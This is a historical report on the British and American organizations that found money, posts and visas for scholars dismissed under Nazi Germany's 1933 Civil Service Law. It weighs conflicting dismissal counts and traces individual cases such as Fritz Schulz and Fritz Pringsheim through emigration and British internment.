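# Rescue organizations for scholars displaced from Nazi Germany, 1933–1945

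## The dismissals of 1933 and what a dismissed scholar needed

Between 1933 and 1945 a few private organizations tried to find money and posts for university teachers whom the Nazi government had put out of work. The main ones were the Academic Assistance Council in London (the Council), the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars in New York (the Emergency Committee) and the Notgemeinschaft in Zurich, a self-help group run by dismissed scholars. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave large grants. None of them had enough for everyone, so each had to decide whom to help first and whom to turn away. Nearly all of this work began in the spring and summer of 1933, in response to a single German statute.

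### The Civil Service Law

On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after Hitler became chancellor, the German government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (the Civil Service Law). The German states ran the universities and professors were civil servants, so the law applied to them.

The archive German History in Documents and Images has the law's text in English. Section 3 retired officials "of non-Aryan descent". Section 4 allowed ministries to dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty to the new state, and section 6 allowed them to retire officials merely to simplify administration. Nobody could appeal. Four days later, the *First Ordinance to Implement the Law* (1933), in Tschentscher's translation, defined anyone with one Jewish parent or grandparent as non-Aryan. Baptism made no difference. Officials appointed after the outbreak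 of war in 1914 had to prove their descent with birth and marriage certificates, and doubtful cases went to a "specialist for race research" at the Interior Ministry. On 6 May, a *Third Ordinance* (1933), also translated by Tschentscher, confirmed that the law covered university professors, even those who had already given up their duties, and revoked the teaching licence of everyone removed under the law.

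Three groups of non-Aryans could stay at first: those in service since 1 August 1914, those who had fought at the front for Germany or its allies, and those who had lost a father or son in the war. Officials read the front-service clause narrowly. According to *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024), an economic study of Jewish academics under the Nazis, only men who had faced enemy fire qualified, which excluded military doctors who had worked in field hospitals. Few Jewish professors had been in post since 1914, so most of those exempted were combat veterans. The study found that 77 percent of Jewish academics were dismissed in 1933 or 1934. That figure leaves out people who resigned when they could have stayed, such as the physicist James Franck, who left in protest on 17 April 1933. The chemist Fritz Haber asked to retire two weeks later. *How research and funding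 were “Aryanised”*, the German research funder DFG's account of its own past, reports that Haber was also exempt but did not want special treatment while Jewish staff at the same institute lost their jobs.

It is not quite clear how much the exemptions protected scholars. Becker and colleagues write that the authorities enforced them strictly. In *Pretexts, Forms, and the Extent of Emigration and Persecution*, a chapter on mathematicians, Siegmund-Schultze (2009) found instead that officials in many cases dismissed people whom the law protected, then temporarily reinstated them. Officials also had other ways to remove protected scholars. Edmund Landau, a number theorist at Göttingen, was formally exempt as a prewar civil servant, but he eventually resigned "voluntarily" after Nazi students, working with the ministry, boycotted his lectures. A dataset of legal grounds for dismissal would record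 that as a resignation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The exemptions ended in 1935. The Reich Citizenship Law of 15 September, one of the Nuremberg Laws, reserved full political rights for people of "German or kindred blood". Its first regulation, dated 14 November (also available from German History in Documents and Images), barred Jews from public office and retired the remaining Jewish civil servants as of 31 December. Front-line veterans kept a full pension. The regulation also defined Jews more narrowly than the 1933 ordinance had. A Jew was now someone with three or four Jewish grandparents, or with two and another tie, such as membership of a Jewish congregation or a Jewish spouse. Siegmund-Schultze points out that the narrower definition did not help scholars with one Jewish grandparent who had already lost their posts in 1933. From 1937 the authorities increasingly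 scrutinized spouses, and scholars who would not leave a Jewish husband or wife also lost their jobs.

By 1939 about a fifth of Germany's academics had lost their positions.

### Why the counts differ

Anyone who reads about these events will meet several totals for the dismissed, and they don't measure the same thing.

The earliest careful count of scholars who lost their posts is 1,202, which the Council published in its first annual report in May 1934. *Refugee Professors*, a newspaper summary of that report in the archive Papers Past, explains that the figure covered everyone the Council knew from reliable sources to have lost a post at a university or an institution of the same rank. It included people who had stayed in Germany, people who had never asked the Council for help, and people dismissed for political reasons. The physicist Lord Rutherford, who was the Council's president,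 wrote in *The Wandering Scholars* of colleagues expelled for pacifist or internationalist convictions as well as for their ancestry. Some contemporaries overlooked the political cases. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reveal Exiles Assisted by Rockefeller*, a report on the work of the League of Nations' refugee office, gave 1,202 as the number of Jewish scholars dismissed under the "Aryan" clause.

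In 1936 the Notgemeinschaft had a list of displaced scholars printed in London to help them find work. Cox, of the London School of Economics, writes in an essay on the Council that the list has 1,639 names from 60 disciplines. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) gives a count of nearly 1,800. The supplement probably explains the difference, since the copy at Kenyon College consists of a 125-page list from autumn 1936 and a separate 16-page booklet. The list is longer than the Council's count partly because it is later, and by then the end of the exemptions had removed a second group of people from their posts. It also includes many people who were not Jewish, among them communists, critics of the government, and husbands and wives of Jews.

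Becker and colleagues searched more thoroughly but arrive at a smaller number, 1,370. They began with the 1936 list and its 1937 update, then checked it against 60 studies of single universities and 16 of single subjects. This turned up people the list had missed, including some who had died before it was compiled. But they counted only academics with at least one Jewish grandparent, which excludes people dismissed only for their politics or because of a spouse. The historian Grüttner has published 1,300 short biographies of scholars dismissed from the 23 universities that existed in 1933. That collection leaves out the technical universities and research institutes, which Becker and colleagues include.

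Scholars dismissed for their political beliefs appear to have been a minority. Becker and colleagues found well over a thousand dismissed academics of Jewish descent, most of them removed early. Siegmund-Schultze estimates that about 90 percent of persecuted mathematicians fell under the "non-Aryan" definition, though mathematics may have been unusual. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Cox's claim that most of those dismissed by the autumn of 1933 lost their jobs for their political beliefs, and a third for being Jewish.

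None of these totals is the number of people who needed rescue. Nobody had that number, though it was the one that would have helped a fund decide how much to raise.

### German academic ranks

A scholar's rank determined what they lost in 1933 and later affected who got help. Full professors held chairs and were salaried civil servants. Extraordinary professors ranked below them, with less standing and often less pay. Privatdozenten had earned the right to lecture, normally by writing a second thesis after the doctorate, but were not civil servants. Siegmund-Schultze notes that they usually received no salary, only the fees their students paid. The government extended the Civil Service Law to Privatdozenten on 6 May 1933. Assistants worked under a professor in an institute, laboratory or clinic, and some were also Privatdozenten.

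The junior ranks had no real equivalent abroad. An American dean might know a full professor from Göttingen by reputation, but would have had much more trouble judging a young Privatdozent with a handful of papers in German. Physics Today reports that a sizable share of entries in the 1936 list end with the abbreviation for "unplaced", particularly those for scientists early in their careers.

### What a scholar needed in order to continue

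To keep working, a dismissed scholar needed an income, a host institution, permission to enter the host's country, and permission and money to leave Germany. Lacking any one of these could stop a career.

Income was the most immediate problem. The Civil Service Law gave no pension to people dismissed for descent or politics after less than ten years' service, which affected the young most. Those dismissed on political grounds under section 4 received three months' salary and then three-quarters of the normal pension. Officials sometimes invented political grounds to pay this lower rate, and Siegmund-Schultze remarks that this made dismissal under the "Aryan" section almost desirable. Even a full pension was of little use abroad, because the recipient had to spend it in Germany. The mother of the mathematician Ernst Hellinger was still drawing on her son's pension there in 1940, a year after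 he had emigrated.

Dismissed scholars could find little other academic work in Germany. The DFG stopped giving fellowships to non-Aryans in the spring of 1933, although its vice-president acknowledged that the Civil Service Law did not apply to fellowships. Some of the dismissed could not even get into libraries and laboratories. Their colleagues did little. The chemist Otto Hahn suggested a joint protest to Max Planck, president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes. Planck replied that for every 30 professors who protested, 150 would come out for Hitler the next day because they wanted the jobs.

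So the scholar needed a host abroad, and 1933 was a very bad year to look for one because the Depression had cut university budgets and frozen hiring. More than 2,000 American professors, almost a tenth of the profession, lost their posts between 1930 and 1933, according to Epstein's *Refugee Scholars*, a review of Laurel Leff's *Well Worth Saving*. Hiring a German was both a financial and a political risk for a college. *Foreign Refugee Scholars at Wilson*, an exhibit by Wilson College, a Pennsylvania college that took in refugees, describes how colleges feared both being "saddled with a refugee" and being criticized for passing over unemployed Americans. Rescue organizations had to take that resentment into account when they designed their offers.

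Nearly a third of the dismissed scholars came from medicine, Cox writes, and until the war the British medical profession successfully resisted letting refugee doctors practise. They could still find research places in laboratories, but they could not fall back on a medical career. By May 1934 only 389 of the Council's 1,202 scholars had found a place anywhere outside Germany, and most of those places were temporary.

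The US Immigration Act of 1924 set a yearly limit for each nationality, and Germany's was 25,957. Anyone who came under that limit needed a quota visa and competed for it with every other German who wanted to leave. Section 4(d) of the act exempted ministers of religion and professors, who could enter on a non-quota visa with a wife and unmarried children under 18. To qualify, a professor had to have worked as one continuously for at least the two years immediately before applying, and had to be coming solely to do the same work, which in practice meant already having an American job.

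Taken literally, the two-year rule counted against scholars because the Nazis had dismissed them. Someone barred from teaching in 1933 who applied in 1936 no longer had two recent years of teaching. The word "professor" also did not clearly cover assistants or full-time researchers. Much therefore depended on how each US consul applied the rule. Since the visa required a job, a college's decision to hire a scholar often determined whether that person could enter the country.

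Becker and colleagues found no formal restriction on emigration from Germany for most of the 1930s, but leaving was financially ruinous. When a Jewish citizen left, or when officials merely thought they were about to, the state used the Reich Flight Tax to confiscate their assets. A professor who had saved for thirty years could arrive in London or New York with very little money and no access to their pension. This is why so much of the rescue work consisted of paying salaries, since advice and introductions were useful but did not cover living expenses.

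### From saving careers to saving lives

*Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis* (Malherek, 2019) recounts that in 1933 the leaders of the Council and the Emergency Committee thought the German crisis would probably pass, and they set out to create extraordinary, temporary positions. Scholars who had lost their posts could leave or stay at home and hope, and about half left fairly soon. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Aiding the Exiles* cites a Council inquiry that found roughly 600 emigrants among 1,200 to 1,300 displaced scholars.

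The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 left much less reason to hope. The veterans and prewar officials who had kept their posts now lost them too. One was Eugen Mittwoch, a Berlin professor who had stayed on under a special exemption for work "in the interest of the Reich". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Dismissal Letter for Professor Eugen Mittwoch* shows his notice of December 1935, signed by Hitler and Göring. Mittwoch received a pension, which most dismissed Jewish academics did not, and stayed in Germany.

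Staying became more directly dangerous in 1938. Germany annexed Austria in March and began to take Czechoslovakia apart in the autumn, so scholars in Vienna and Prague needed the same help as those in Berlin. In November, Nazis burned synagogues and killed Jews across the country in the pogrom known as Kristallnacht. Mittwoch fled after it and died in London in 1942. Far more people were now trying to get out, but almost no government at that year's international conference at Evian agreed to take more of them.

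In October 1940 the Nazis deported 7,000 Jews from southern Germany to camps in southern France. Some could still emigrate from there. Robert Liefmann, an economist from Freiburg, was interned in the camp at Gurs. He was about to leave for a position at New York University, but fell ill and died.

By October 1941 the government had stopped letting Jews emigrate and had begun systematic deportations to the death camps. A Jewish scholar still in Germany could no longer leave legally, even with an offer from a university abroad.

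## The Academic Assistance Council in Britain

The Academic Assistance Council opened in London less than seven weeks after the Civil Service Law. It collected money, mostly from British academics and their sympathizers, paid small grants to dismissed scholars who had somewhere to work, and acted as an employment exchange for the rest. In 1936 it renamed itself the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. In this report, "the Council" refers to the organization under both names.

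### Beveridge, Szilard and the founding

William Beveridge described the Council's founding in a 1959 memoir, which Cox summarizes. In the spring of 1933, Beveridge, then director of the London School of Economics (LSE), was in a Vienna hotel with the economist Lionel Robbins when another economist, Ludwig von Mises, came in with a newspaper that listed dismissed professors. Beveridge went home, started a fund at LSE and recruited Lord Rutherford and other well-known scientists.

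The memoir leaves out Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for Vienna and met Beveridge there. According to Cohen (2021), in *Challenging the injustice of wartime internment*, Szilard was already convinced that scholars would need rescuing and urged Beveridge to create a committee in England. Beveridge told Szilard to come to London and "prod" him, and Szilard did so.

The two accounts are compatible, and both rest largely on what people remembered decades later. One useful document from the time is a letter of 27 April 1933, listed in Jacob Giltaij's notes on parts of the Council's archive, in which Beveridge was already discussing the defence of academic freedom with the master of Balliol College, Oxford. So Beveridge was at work within three weeks of the law, though this doesn't settle who had the idea first. Szilard could not have carried it out alone in any case, and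 admitted to Beveridge that he lacked "a knowledge of the English way of doing things".

Forty-one prominent people signed the founding statement of 22 May, among them the economist John Maynard Keynes and seven Nobel laureates. The Royal Society lent the Council two small offices. Walter Adams, a young history lecturer, became the full-time general secretary. Szilard recruited Esther Simpson as Adams's assistant, at a third of her previous salary at the World Alliance of YMCAs. She stayed for nearly forty years, and most of the letters in the scholars' files seem to be to or from her or her colleagues.

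### Why the Council did not protest

The founding statement avoided any criticism of Germany. The signatories said their action implied "no judgement on forms of government" (quoted in the University of London's *Herr Professor and other academic refugees from the Nazis*). They added that the issue was not only a Jewish one and that many victims had no Jewish connection. This was true, but Brinson (2006), in *Science in Exile*, a study of refugees at Imperial College London, estimates that the Nazis had dismissed about 90 percent of the exiled academics on racial grounds.

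According to Cox, the founders were cautious because they did not want to provoke officials in either country and feared that talking about Jews would stir up antisemitism in Britain. Beveridge remarked that protests would "butter no parsnips", meaning that they would achieve nothing. Cox thinks that Beveridge would still have liked to stress that Jews were the main victims, and that others on the Council held back. But the letter of 27 April proposes to defend academic freedom "quite apart from the Jewish issue", which suggests, though only weakly, that Beveridge shared the policy from the start. Cox also suspects a connection between the policy and Simpson's change of name. She came from a Jewish family in Leeds and was called Esther Sinovitch until she anglicized her name in September 1933.

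In October 1933 Albert Einstein spoke to 10,000 people at the Albert Hall to raise money for refugees, after the organizers had asked him not to condemn the Nazi government. The chemist Max Perutz, himself a refugee, thought this request was a mistake. He argued in *How Fifi became free* (Times Higher Education, 1997) that the Nazis took the academics' silence for approval, and that the British government took it as support for treating Germany as a barrier against communism.

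It's hard to check how either government interpreted the Council's silence, but there is better evidence that neutrality helped with the universities. At Imperial College, a committee suggested in 1934 that foreign guests should promise not to engage in political propaganda. Henry Tizard, the college's head, refused to join a Council appeal in 1938 because he was unhappy about its activities. In reply, the physiologist A. V. Hill, one of the Council's leaders, asked whether Tizard was confusing it with "some Communist organisation". Tizard joined within a month, once the Council had cleared up his doubts, and many of the college's senior staff followed. A body that campaigned openly against Hitler would probably have had fewer laboratories to send scholars to. *The Society for the Protection of Science and Learning and the Politicization* (Zimmerman, 2006) argues that the Council did eventually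 raise political awareness among British scientists and help to unite them against the Nazi attack on academic freedom.

### Where the money came from

Academics were the first to contribute. Rutherford reported that LSE staff had volunteered a percentage of their salaries for three years. Cambridge colleges gave more than £1,000, and Manchester raised its own fund for the 16 scholars it had invited. The Council took in £13,223 in its first year. Nearly a fifth of this, £2,500, came from the Central British Fund for German Jewry, although the Council was trying not to be seen as a Jewish organization.

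The Council had raised about £100,000 by the outbreak of war. *22 May 1933* (2023), published by the same organization under its present name, Cara (the Council for At-Risk Academics), puts this at £4 million in today's money. Perutz writes that most of it came from private individuals. The Council also asked the banks and firms of the City of London for money, but they gave nothing.

The Council would use only money that British universities could not otherwise have had. Rutherford explained that it could not risk harming the economic interests of British university teachers, because it depended on their sympathy. The concern was realistic, since British universities had recently cut staff and salaries and postponed promotions. The Association of University Teachers, the academics' union, passed a resolution for academic freedom in May 1933 but also saw the refugees as a possible threat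 to its members' jobs. R. J. Tabor, a botanist at Imperial and the union's treasurer for many years, sat on the Council's executive and spoke up for the Council at the union's conferences every year. In May 1935 Adams told Tabor that the Council could continue for another twelve months, largely thanks to the union's help.

The Council could plan only about twelve months ahead. In the spring of 1934 it had almost run out of money, and it warned that it might have to stop supporting scholars it had already brought into British laboratories. According to the annual report summarized in Papers Past, this would leave them worse off than before, because other European countries had meanwhile become less willing to take refugees.

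### From questionnaire to renewal

Applicants first filled in a questionnaire, and the office kept a card index. The form asked for name, age, field, religion, reason for dismissal, former income, languages, family and preferred country. Some questions were about the applicant's need and others about how easily the Council could place them.

Next the office collected opinions on the applicant's work, which was awkward because the people who knew it best were often still in Germany. Giltaij notes that the Berlin jurist Fritz Schulz wrote on the form that he could not give German references under the circumstances, and instead named three specialists in Roman law in Britain. For scientists, the Council could ask volunteers to interview applicants in their own field, and four professors at Imperial offered to do this. With so few referees, one person's taste could matter a good deal. When the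 Council asked the Cambridge jurist W. W. Buckland about two scholars of Roman law, Levy and Fritz Pringsheim, he ranked Levy higher, partly because Levy was less radical in criticizing the ancient texts, a reason that a Council secretary could hardly have known how to weigh (Giltaij's notes on Pringsheim record the letter).

An allocation committee under Beveridge then limited grants to those with the best chance of a job later. In practice, the University of London explains, this meant established academics with an international reputation who were neither too young nor too old. The office advised others to try industry or teaching. Cohen adds that the committee tended to choose people who could most benefit Britain. Selecting for job prospects made sense if the Council could only pay for a year or two, because a grant to someone whom nobody would hire afterwards just postponed the problem.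 But it also meant that the people with the fewest alternatives were the least likely to get help.

High standards could also keep the numbers down. Kenneth Sisam of Oxford University Press distributed a separate fund for refugee scholars during the war and had devised its scholarly standard. Without such a barrier, he wrote in 1942, "we should be overwhelmed with all Jewry". The letter is in the Press's archive and is quoted here from Giltaij's notes. The Council was not responsible for that fund, though it dealt with Sisam.

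The grant was £182 a year for a single scholar and £250 for a married one. Brinson calls this the barest subsistence level and puts the two amounts at about £7,250 and £10,000 in 2006 values. Some scholars received less. Eugen Glückauf, a young chemist, first worked at Imperial without pay, then got £120 and married on the strength of it. He later recalled paying 15 shillings for a furnished room and 15 shillings for food, and cycling to the laboratory in summer to save the fares.

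Scholars with grants still needed somewhere to work, so the Council asked universities to take them as "research guests", with the use of libraries and laboratories but no salary. By May 1934 London had taken 67, Cambridge 31, Oxford 17 and Manchester 16. Some hosts were reluctant. Imperial took three, and Tizard told Hill in 1935 that many of its governors thought they had "done quite enough for displaced scientists already".

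Because the host and the Council decided separately, some people got a place without a grant. Imperial gave the mineralogist Günther Nagelschmidt a free place, and the head of its geology department told the Council that Nagelschmidt was the only investigator he had met who could discuss a particular problem with him. The Council gave Nagelschmidt no money, and he had to leave for a job at an agricultural research station. Otto Kantorowicz studied powdered metals, and two professors and his eminent father wrote on his behalf. He didn't get a grant either, and found temporary work designing exhibits for the Science Museum.

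Meanwhile the search for a permanent post continued. The Council had correspondents across the British Empire and in Russia, China, Japan and South America. It needed strong recommendations from hosts, but did not always get them. The physicist G. P. Thomson wrote that Charlotte Kellner, a spectroscopist at Imperial, was doing high-quality work but was unlikely to get a university post in Britain. He added that this would not be "especially desirable" anyway, given how many British subjects could fill one.

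Kellner lived on a series of small grants from the Council and the Jewish Professional Committee, another relief body. By 1936 this money seemed to have run out, and the Council urged her to give up research and become a translator. A colleague found her a Rockefeller grant instead, and Imperial later employed her as a demonstrator, but she did not become a lecturer until 1945. The Council could be flexible with smaller amounts. It lent the insect physiologist Gottfried Fraenkel £37 10s., which he later repaid, while Imperial spent eight months deciding whether to appoint him.

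### Fritz Schulz and Fritz Pringsheim

Schulz's file is one of the fullest, and it shows how long the process could take even for a widely admired scholar. By September 1933 the Council had a note describing him as the first professor of Roman law in Germany. The authorities had not yet dismissed him, but had told him that they would transfer him to another university. In December 1935 he wrote to London to ask about a post in South America, but nothing came of it. A year later Adams sent his papers to one of the British referees and mentioned that Schulz was in desperate need.

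The file resumes in the autumn of 1938. F. A. Mann, a lawyer in London who had been Schulz's student, wrote to the Notgemeinschaft that Schulz's life was in acute danger, and it passed the letter on to the Council. Balliol College was willing to pay Schulz £100, and Oxford University Press would match that for a book. On 29 December David Cleghorn Thomson, by then the general secretary, called this "a very good case" and promised to start the next day on the application to the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Five days later he changed his mind. Giltaij quotes his explanation that it did not seem safe to bring over "a man almost 60 years old without more permanent plans".

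The difficulty was who would support Schulz when the money ended. The British cabinet had decided in April 1933 that it would welcome eminent refugees, but that none of them could become a charge on the taxpayer. According to Giltaij's notes on the visa file, Thomson told Balliol that the Home Office would not consider two years of academic support sufficient for someone of Schulz's age. Schulz waited, and in the spring he got as far as the Netherlands on a temporary permit. On 7 July 1939 his brother-in-law in New York, Alfred Plaut, cabled that he was ready to pay for Schulz's maintenance in England. The Council applied a week later, taking full responsibility for the couple, and by 10 August the Home Office had authorized their visas. Schulz hurried out of the Netherlands at the end of the month, just before Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, leaving his furniture and library behind.

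It took three and a half years to secure a promise, from a relative, to support Schulz in old age. The visa then took about a month. Balliol and the Press paid nearly all the costs of his first year in Oxford, and the Council seems to have contributed about £50. Its work was to find out what the Home Office would accept, vouch for Schulz and handle the money. It also gave an estate agent a reference for him as a tenant.

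Pringsheim, a jurist from Freiburg, had kept his post until 1935 because he had fought at the front. He was younger than Schulz and had a better offer, £200 a year from Merton College, Oxford, but with six sons he could not accept unless somebody added to it. In October 1938 the Council added £50, which brought him up to its usual rate for a married scholar. He was still in Germany when the Nazis arrested Jewish men across the country in November. Giltaij records that on 14 November Thomson told the Home Office that Pringsheim was in a concentration camp and asked it to let him into Britain. He was free by the start of December. A promise of entry to Britain can only have helped, but it is unclear how much credit the Council deserves, because a family friend later attributed the release to a former pupil of Pringsheim's who had become an influential lawyer in Berlin.

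### The list of 1936

Handling cases one at a time, as with Schulz, was slow, and the Council could not know of every vacancy. In 1936 it published the *List of Displaced German Scholars* jointly with the Emergency Committee and the Notgemeinschaft, partly with Rockefeller money. The list could reach universities where the Council had no correspondents. A university with an opening in pharmacology, for example, could look up the pharmacologists, see which had no post, and write to London.

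It also made it possible to count the scholars. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, citing the Rockefeller Foundation's annual report, reported that 835 of the 1,639 scholars had found positions abroad by the end of 1936, in 46 countries. Of these positions, 432 appeared to be permanent and 403 temporary. The other 804 scholars had no known academic post abroad, but not all of them were looking for one. Some had stayed in Germany, and some had presumably retired or changed profession.

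This was progress from May 1934, when a little under a third of the known dismissed scholars had places abroad. Rutherford had hoped for more. He wrote in 1934 that the great need was to keep scholars in research for two more years, after which the world would have recognized their abilities and the problem would "solve itself". Two and a half years later, only about a quarter of the people on the list had permanent posts. It is uncertain how much the list helped, because the figures come from the end of the year in which it appeared. Most of the 835 must have found their places earlier or by other means.

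### A permanent body

In 1936 the founders abandoned the idea that the Council would be temporary. The Bodleian Libraries' *Archive of the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning* describes the new arrangement, which had an advisory council, an executive committee, a grants committee and a small secretariat.

In a 1936 proposal for a survey of the whole refugee problem, Adams warned the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London to assume that the number of refugees would increase (Academic Assistance Council, 1936). An outline filed with the proposal mentions possible "panic migrations" of Jews from Poland, Austria or Romania. Adams asked for no more than £250 for the preliminary study, the cost of supporting one married scholar for a year. The people running the Council foresaw something like the crisis of 1938, but this did not bring in much more money. By the summer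 of 1939 the Council's register listed 1,370 people from Germany, 463 from Austria, 194 from Italy, 107 from Czechoslovakia and 78 from Spain.

Medicine remained the hardest field, since the doctors' and dentists' associations still opposed letting refugees practise. The Council's files on the scholars it assisted fill 246 boxes, of which 68 concern the medical sciences. Oskar Fehr had run one of Germany's most important eye clinics for nearly thirty years. He could practise in Britain only after retraining and taking a degree from Edinburgh in 1943, when he was over 70.

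### Internment in 1940

At the start of the war, the government had sorted German and Austrian refugees by security risk and left most of the scholars at liberty. In May 1940, as the German army advanced through western Europe, the government began to intern them anyway. It arrested about 26,700 refugees, including people whom its own tribunals had cleared. According to Perutz, about 500 of them were scholars. It sent Perutz and others to camps in Canada or Australia.

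Huyton, an internment camp near Liverpool, held many of the Council's scholars. It lacked beds and furniture, and older men had no medicine except aspirin, which they had to buy. Several internees killed themselves in early July. A 62-year-old chemistry professor, who had already been in a concentration camp in Germany, killed himself rather than let the police take him.

The Home Office agreed to consider appeals from the Council, but only for people who had lost university teaching or research posts. Simpson worked on these with Hill and with Eleanor Rathbone, a member of parliament who ran her own refugee committee and had visited Huyton. According to Cohen, Simpson and Rathbone exchanged names almost daily. When somebody fell outside the Council's remit, such as a schoolteacher, a doctor or a Shakespeare scholar without a university post, Simpson tried to find another body to appeal.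 In September she wrote that there was "no rhyme nor reason" in who got out. The British Academy had put the art historians of the Warburg Institute, a research library that had moved from Hamburg to London, at the top of its list, yet by 18 September the Home Office had freed none of them. Many refugee scientists in Cambridge faced a further obstacle because the local tribunal judge had put them in a more suspect category. He reasoned that Cambridge would be an excellent place for Germany to send spies disguised as refugee scientists.

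Police detained Schulz on 5 July, three days after the Council had written that it was glad he was exempt from internment. Oxford University put his name on its own list for release, and the Council asked the Press to confirm that his work was of national importance. The Council generally stopped paying grants to people in the camps, but Balliol insisted that its payments continue, and the Council forwarded them to his wife Martha, who also had to apply for public relief. When Schulz came home in October, he called internment "an experience I would not have missed" and reported that he had learned some sociology.

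Pringsheim's case was more difficult. His son had put up a radio aerial on the roof without a licence, and the Home Office was holding the family under special instructions. In August his wife wrote that a law faculty in New York had offered him a post, but he was still in the camp and could not take it. In November the Home Office refused to release him. An Oxford law professor told Adams privately that the Pringsheims had not made a good impression at Merton, and that the college's staff would not press the case. On 26 November Adams decided to take no further steps for the moment. The next day Simpson wrote to two of Pringsheim's old referees for statements about his loyalty. One was supportive, and the other said he could do nothing. She had also asked the secretary of the British Academy to take up the case again. The Home Office released Pringsheim on 6 December, and Adams thought Simpson's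 further application was probably the reason.

Scholars who were released did not always get useful jobs. A rule kept even British subjects with foreign-born parents out of government departments, and Hill spent much effort arguing that refugee scientists could help with the war. Perutz had the impression that the prejudice gradually gave way and that most of the scientists found war work.

### Did the Council "rescue" scholars?

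Accounts of the Council often describe it as having rescued between 1,500 and 2,000 academics. Cara, which gives this range, says more carefully that it "helped" them. Cox gives a lower figure of at least 900 by the outbreak of war. The higher numbers are suspiciously close to the size of the register, which had about 2,000 names in 1939 and over 2,500 by 1945. Cohen believes that everyone on the register received some kind of help, though this could be a letter of introduction or a parcel of clothes.

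The Council can't have given a living to anything like 2,000 people. If it had spent the whole £100,000 on grants at the married rate and nothing on its office, it could have paid for 400 years of support, or about ten weeks for each person on the register. In the first year, when the press reported that the Council had found places for 389 scholars, it paid grants to 49. Rutherford's wording was that 389 were "known to have found" places. Many owed their places to others, including more than 30 who had gone to the reorganized University of Istanbul. Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British company, paid for several of the most eminent physicists and chemists in Britain under its own scheme.

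The early grants went to scholars who were already in Britain or elsewhere in the Empire, letting them stay and keep working, and did not get people out of Germany. "Rescue", in the sense of saving lives, better describes the Council's work from 1938, when much of it was persuading the Home Office to issue visas. That work cost little and did not show up in the grant totals, but for Schulz it mattered more than the £50.

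Cara also notes that sixteen of those helped later won Nobel Prizes and more than a hundred became fellows of the Royal Society or the British Academy. However, the committee had picked people for their reputations, and many of them would have found another university to take them. A grant probably made more difference to someone like Kellner, whom no university was competing for and who would have left research without one. The Council turned away many others in her position. The archive has 106 boxes of files on applicants the Council neither registered nor funded, including research assistants, technicians and teachers from outside the universities. Some of these applicants had found other support.

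The grants were supposed to lead to a permanent post, but Schulz's file does not record one. He finished a history of Roman legal science, took in lodgers, and lived on money from the Press, the Council and a benefactor whose name he did not know. In June 1948, nearly nine years after he arrived in Oxford, he again asked for temporary support from the Council, which gave him another three months.

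## The Emergency Committee in New York

The Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars began work in New York in May 1933, the same month as the Council in London, and closed in 1945. Unlike the Council, which paid its grants to scholars, the Emergency Committee paid American colleges and universities to employ them. Thousands of scholars wrote to New York for help, but they could get a grant only through an institution willing to host them.

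### The founders

Three New Yorkers started the Committee: the physician and medical researcher Alfred Cohn, the lawyer Bernard Flexner, and the securities analyst and philanthropist Fred Stein. According to Malherek, people in their circle had heard that the Institute of International Education, which organized student exchanges, had a list of displaced German scholars. They asked its director, the political scientist Stephen Duggan, for a meeting. The institute was already getting more requests from Germany than it could handle, and it had some experience with refugees. *A Beacon of Hope* (Witherell 2020), the institute's own history of its rescue work, describes an earlier fund that helped more than 600 students and scholars after the Russian Revolution.

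Some accounts name the wrong Flexner. *Rescue and Flight*, a chapter of *The Last Generation of the German Rabbinate*, credits Abraham Flexner, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The confusion may have arisen because he had joined the Committee's board by 1941.

The New York Public Library's guide to the Committee's archive, *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records* (2013), lists Livingston Farrand, the president of Cornell University, as chairman, Duggan as secretary and Stein as treasurer. Duggan ran the organization in practice. The three officers and two professors, one of them the Columbia geneticist L. C. Dunn, formed an executive committee that chose whom to help. The assistant secretary was Edward R. Murrow, a 25-year-old on Duggan's staff who later became famous for his radio reports from wartime London. His job, in a phrase that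 Epstein quotes, was "a cautious program of cultivation and persuasion" to find colleges that might take a refugee and donors who might pay. He left for the broadcaster CBS in 1935. Betty Drury, who held the same post from 1937 to 1944, later wrote the Committee's history with Duggan.

### Why the money went to colleges

Unlike cash given to a scholar, a grant to a college created the job that a non-quota visa usually required. *Rescue and Flight* adds that a temporary appointment was enough to get a scholar into the country quickly, and a more permanent status could be arranged after arrival.

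The rule also gave universities the first choice. If no institution wanted a scholar, the Committee had nowhere to send the money, no matter how good the scholar was or how much danger they were in.

In January 1934 Cyrus Adler, who headed Jewish colleges in New York and Philadelphia, gave Duggan the names of four possible recruits. One was Julius Lewy, an expert on ancient Assyria, whom Adler called the "chance of a century". By the autumn Adler had received $3,000 from the Committee and hired Lewy and the biblical scholar Alexander Sperber for the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York.

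Guido Kisch, a historian of medieval Jewish law, was harder to place. American law schools had little need for a specialist in German law, and the seminary could not hire him because he had no rabbinical training. His supporters arranged a two-year research fellowship at the American Academy for Jewish Research. AAJR's *Partnership with the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars*, the academy's own account, reports that the academy turned to the Committee after failing to get support from the Rockefeller Foundation. The Committee granted the funds, but the seminary had raised most of them. Sponsors could therefore get around the lack of a suitable post if they were persistent and raised money themselves.

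Universities usually had to be told which displaced scholars were available, and in mathematics it was mostly Oswald Veblen, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, who told them. Siegmund-Schultze (2009), in *Mathematicians Fleeing from Nazi Germany*, describes a meeting that Veblen arranged with the Committee at the end of May 1933, where four American mathematicians discussed about 25 German colleagues. They thought that Issai Schur, who was 58, might be the best of them but was probably too old. They thought Richard Courant, who had run the mathematical institute at Göttingen, was a good administrator but would probably not accept a junior position. They believed Edmund Landau had enough money of his own. In July Veblen sent Duggan a list of 27 names, followed by several more lists.

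Princeton University was the first to offer places. The head of its mathematics department wrote to Duggan about possible openings in nine fields, from archaeology to theoretical physics. Witherell reports that the Committee eventually supported 15 people at the university or the Institute for Advanced Study.

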